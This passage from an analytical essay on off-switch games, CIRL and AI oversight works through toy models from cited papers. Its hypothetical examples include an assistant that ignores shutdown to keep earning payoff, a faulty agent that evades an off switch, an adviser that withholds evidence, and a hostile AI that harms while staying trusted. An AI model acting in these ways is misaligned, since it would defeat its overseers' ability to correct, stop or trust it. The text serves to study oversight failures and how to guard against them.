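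Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate, which would make it safe but practically useless. Even though H and A still share a payoff in this example, H may not want A to ask more often.

The game can also run for many rounds. Suppose A has 100 rounds and two possible actions. It proposes one, and H tells it to shut off. A now knows that this action is bad, but the other has a 1/2 chance of earning 1 per round. Staying on for the remaining 99 rounds is then worth up to 99/2 on average, so A ignores the instruction. Giving H a third reply, which rejects the proposal but leaves A on, fixes this.

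People also make more mistakes when they judge long plans. H could approve only plans that ask her before every step, but then the number of requests, and the payoff lost to them, grows with the number of rounds. In most of these failures, A pauses or asks about something else instead of carrying out the action H rejected. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest studying degrees of willingness to accept correction.

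### When A rules out the truth

More serious failures occur if A gives H's true preferences zero probability. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero whatever H does.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example with a programming error. A safe action earns 1. A risky action earns $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only H knows which. In 10% of cases, A's payoff has the wrong sign and A maximises $2 + 52\theta$ instead. It then prefers the risky action for either value of $\theta$, so no instruction can change its mind, and H loses 50 if $\theta = 1$. Even if everything goes perfectly in the other cases, the average payoff is

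$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 50 = -1.05.$$

Adding an off switch doesn't help if A can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty A expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from shutting down. If the designers hard-code A to obey it, H can order the safe action and press the switch if A does something else. This earns 0.9 on average. But if A can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty A takes it and the average is negative again.

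Designers might reward A for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a correctly working A shuts down and produces nothing for H. If the reward only offsets what A expects to lose by shutting down, A allows the shutdown when avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its payoff, but not when avoiding it would slightly increase its payoff.

The $2e$ bound is useless here because the two payoffs differ by 104 in the worst outcome. Carey notes that an incorrect prior can cause the same failures as an incorrect payoff function, and recommends a small, verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. Carey and Everitt (2023) likewise warn in *Human Control* that an assistant with an inaccurate prior may ignore the instructions that should correct it.

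### Aims that no payoff function expresses

The bound also assumes that numbers can describe what H wants. Garber and colleagues cite research on preferences that common kinds of payoff function cannot express. Suppose H would never accept a higher risk of losing her files to save time. If losing them has a payoff of −1,000 and saving a minute has a payoff of 1, the optimal pair accepts an extra risk of up to about 1 in 1,000 for each minute saved. Raising the penalty to a million lowers the risk the pair accepts but does not eliminate it.

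*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for a richer description of preferences. Non-Archimedean utilities can give one aim absolute priority over another, and incomplete preferences allow a person to rank neither of two options above the other. In a finite game, a designer can imitate absolute priority by setting a penalty large enough to always select the pairs with the lowest risk. But the required penalty depends on the game, so the designer has to know in advance what A will face.

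### Different priors

Suppose that H and A agree on every payoff in the File Deletion Game, but A's prior gives version 2.0 a probability of 90% and H's gives it 50%. By A's prior, running legacy code is worth $0.1 \times 3 - 0.9 \times 1 = -0.6$, so A would rather switch itself off. If H approves only on version 2.0, the players value A's policies as follows:

| A's policy | Value by H's prior | Value by A's prior |
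|---|---|---|
| Run legacy code, wait on modern code | 1.75 | 1.95 |
| Switch off on legacy code, wait on modern code | 1.25 | 2.25 |

Each row shows the policy pair that is best under one player's prior, so the players no longer have a single value to maximise. Averaging the priors would give them one, but someone would have to choose the weights.

Equilibrium analysis doesn't need a single value for each policy pair, because each player uses its own beliefs to choose a best response to the other. Here, A's favourite pair is an equilibrium, but H's is not, because A would deviate from it by switching off on legacy code. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, H interprets a request by applying Bayes' rule to her own prior. Garber and colleagues suggest using perfect Bayesian equilibrium in future work on off-switch games in which the players' priors differ.

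Some apparent differences in priors are differences in information. If A's 90% comes from a survey of computers, a modeler can treat the survey as one of A's observations and keep a common prior. Separate priors are necessary only if the players would disagree even with the same evidence.

Small differences between priors do limited harm, just as small differences between payoffs do. Let $d$ be half the sum of the absolute differences between the two priors' probabilities, and let $R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. A policy pair's values under the two priors then differ by at most $dR$, so H loses at most $2dR$. If A's probability for version 2.0 were 51%, $dR$ would be $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$, and both players would prefer the same pair.

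A difference in priors can also give A a reason to withhold information. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study an adviser who wants the same decision as the decision-maker in every state but has a different prior. Suppose H and A both want an accurate estimate of how long a backup will take, but H expects 10 hours and A expects 12. A then finds evidence for 9 hours, which each would weigh equally with their own prior. If A shows H the evidence, she will set aside 9.5 hours, but A thinks 10.5 would be right. If A says nothing and H infers nothing from the silence, she will set aside 10 hours, which is closer to 10.5, so A keeps quiet.

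If H knows that A does this, she will treat silence as a sign of a shorter backup, which gives A a reason to look for evidence it can show her. Che and Kartik find that an adviser with a slightly different opinion withholds very little and works noticeably harder to find information. They conclude that a decision-maker who can choose among many advisers should prefer one who disagrees a little. This applies to an AI only if it, too, would rather avoid the effort of gathering information.

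Sarıtas, Gezici and Yüksel (2019), in *Hypothesis Testing under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Signaling Game*, study a sender who transmits a noisy signal about which of two hypotheses is true. When sender and receiver share priors and costs, the signal is almost always informative in equilibrium. When they don't, it may carry no information. Small differences in priors or costs hardly affect behaviour near the fully shared case in Nash equilibrium, but they can change it when the sender commits to a policy first. Committing first is therefore a less reliable way to coordinate than it seemed under a common payoff. If the two payoffs differ by at most $e$, the leader can still get within $2e$ of its best possible payoff by announcing its half of the policy pair that achieves it, so small differences may greatly change its policy but not its payoff.

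### Potential games

Players with different payoffs can still have the same incentives as players who share one. In a potential game, as mentioned earlier, a single function $\Phi$ tracks what each player gains or loses by changing policy alone. Each player's value then has the form

$$V_i(\pi) = \Phi(\pi) + U_i(\pi_{-i}),$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is the other player's policy. Player $i$ cannot affect the last term, so it acts as if its payoff were $\Phi$.

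This does not guarantee a good result. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, is a potential game. Suppose two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 4 and the other earns 0. A player always gains 1 by defecting, so the number of defectors is a potential. This potential is highest when both defect, but both players would earn more if they both cooperated.

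*The Oversight Game* uses potential games to study when an AI's autonomy is safe. H can intervene only if A asks and she has chosen to oversee it. Both know the state, so there is none of the private information in Tong's later version. The main theorem adds an "ask-burden" assumption, which is that $U_H$ does not fall when A switches from asking to acting. If H's policy stays the same, this switch changes her value by

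$$\Delta V_H = \Delta \Phi + \Delta U_H = \Delta V_A + \Delta U_H \;\ge\; \Delta V_A.$$

So if A gains by switching to acting without asking, H cannot lose. The same holds for a series of such switches if each one benefits A.

The proof is valid, but it relies heavily on its assumption. By the equation, $\Delta U_H \ge 0$ means exactly that H gains at least as much as A whenever A stops asking. Anyone who could verify this for a real assistant would already know most of the theorem's conclusion. The assumption fails in the prisoner's dilemma, with cooperating in place of asking, because $U_H$ falls from 3 to −1 when A defects.

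Giving both players the same reward satisfies both conditions. *The Oversight Game* also gives an example with different rewards, where H can only shut A down and H alone bears the cost of being asked, but the proof assumes that a potential exists. Suppose that in a single round the action is worth $v_H$ to H and $v_A$ to A, and that A starts by asking and H by trusting. A switches to acting, H switches to overseeing, A returns to asking, and H returns to trusting. The moving player's gains at these four steps are 0, 0, $-v_A$ and $v_H$. In a potential game these gains must sum to zero, because $\Phi$ returns to its starting value. So $v_H = v_A$, and the players' payoffs can differ only by the cost of being asked.

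The guarantee weakens gradually if the rewards are only approximately shared. If each player's reward is within $\kappa$ of a common reward in every round, a switch to acting that benefits A reduces H's value by at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. This is the $2e$ bound with $e = 2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, since the two players' rewards can differ by up to $2\kappa$ per round.

Another theorem covers a shared reward with penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. Among the policy pairs that never do anything unsafe, the one with the lowest oversight penalties is an equilibrium if the players consider only safe alternatives. But this game also has bad equilibria. Suppose the penalty is 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If A never asks and H never oversees, neither gains by changing policy alone, so they lose 50 at every danger when they could lose only 0.2 by asking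 and overseeing. The players can easily leave this equilibrium, since A does better by asking as soon as it expects H to oversee more than one time in 500.

In the experiments, learning did lead to good equilibria. In a grid world with lava, violations fell from about 15% to zero. In tasks with simulated email, payment and other tools, two language models played A and H. A asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, while H oversaw at 99.8% and 2.7%. No people took part and both models had the same reward, so this test shows that the models can learn to coordinate, but not what happens when their aims differ. In another grid-world test, the players had different costs for asking and overseeing, and they still avoided all violations, though they intervened at different rates.

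### Several people with different aims

An assistant that serves several people cannot share a payoff with all of them if they want different things. Its designers can give it a weighted average of the users' payoffs, but users may then gain by misrepresenting their preferences. Suppose A sets an office to the average of the temperatures two people ask for. If they want 18 and 22 degrees and say so, A sets it to 20. If the first person asks for 14 instead, A sets it to 18, which is what that person wanted. If everyone shared one payoff, nobody could gain by lying like this.

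Xu and colleagues study teams whose members pursue their own goals. They find the exact condition under which every equilibrium is also best for the team. When this condition fails, they bound how far equilibria can fall short of the team's best outcome and show how a leader can reduce this shortfall by adjusting the members' incentives. The leader does not know exactly what the members want, so it first learns a model of their behaviour from the equilibria they reach. Their model does not include chance events. *The Oversight Game* conjectures that its guarantees could extend to many people and AI agents in one potential game, but leaves this to future work.

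### Is a shared payoff the best case?

Defenders of the common-payoff model can reply that it describes what designers should aim for. *The Oversight Game* treats its conditions as specifications for an interface, not as facts about existing systems. Commenting on the fragility results, Gleave points out that every method can fail if designers implement it wrongly. He adds that, as far as he knows, the inventors of CIRL never believed it solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. Garber and colleagues treat the model as a best case for A's incentives.

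A shared payoff is best for H's payoff, since no policy pair can earn her more than $V^*$, but it doesn't necessarily make A defer the most. Suppose A receives a private bonus for waiting in the File Deletion Game. If the bonus is above 3/2, A waits on legacy code too, so it always defers to H, and her payoff falls from 7/4 to 1. A finding that an ideal assistant bypasses H therefore shows that a shared goal doesn't guarantee deference. That is enough to justify caution, but it doesn't prove that every less ideal assistant will bypass her. Reassuring results, such as the one that A can always wait for a better-informed H, depend much more directly on the shared payoff.

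### Testing how close a system is

A's good behavior is weak evidence that it shares H's payoff. In the File Deletion Game, suppose A counts a crash as a loss of $k$ instead of 5. If H approves modern code only on version 2.0, then for any positive $k$ A does better by waiting when the code is modern, so an observer cannot tell from A's choices whether $k$ is 5 or 0.1.

An experiment could distinguish an A that shares H's payoff from one with a small $k$ by making H less reliable. Suppose H wrongly refuses a fraction $r$ of good requests, and A knows this from her record. When A sees modern code, running it is worth $(5-k)/2$ to A and waiting for approval is worth $5(1-r)/2$, so A waits only if $k > 5r$. An A that shares H's payoff would keep waiting for approval however often she wrongly refused, as long as she sometimes approved. An A with $k = 0.1$ would stop waiting once she refused more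 than 2% of good requests. Researchers could measure other payoffs similarly, focusing on outcomes that are rare in training but that A could cause.

Asking A for its probabilities before and after H corrects it could test A's prior. If H corrects A clearly and repeatedly but its estimate of what she wants never changes, A may have ruled out what she actually wants, as in Carey's example. The test would also have to check that A acts on the probabilities it reports.

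Analysts can include any doubt that such tests leave in the model. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies a designer who delegates to an AI without knowing whether it is aligned. In one case, a misaligned AI chooses when to recommend a treatment so as to do as much harm as possible while keeping its advice worth following.

We can do a similar calculation for the File Deletion Game. Suppose A wants the opposite of what H wants with probability $m$, and otherwise shares her payoff. As long as $m$ is below 5/8, H's best policy is still to approve only on version 2.0. A hostile A would wait on legacy code and never on modern code, which earns her −1/4 on average. Her expected payoff is therefore

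$$\tfrac{7}{4}(1 - m) - \tfrac{1}{4}m = \tfrac{7}{4} - 2m.$$

If the designers instead force A to wait every time, H earns 1 whatever A wants. Letting A act without asking is better only if $m$ is below 3/8. If a hostile A could also take an action that loses H 100, $m$ would have to be below 0.74%. If the chance that A is hostile starts at 10% and an aligned A always passes a test, passing would reduce $m$ that far only if a hostile A had less than about a 1 in 15 chance of passing.
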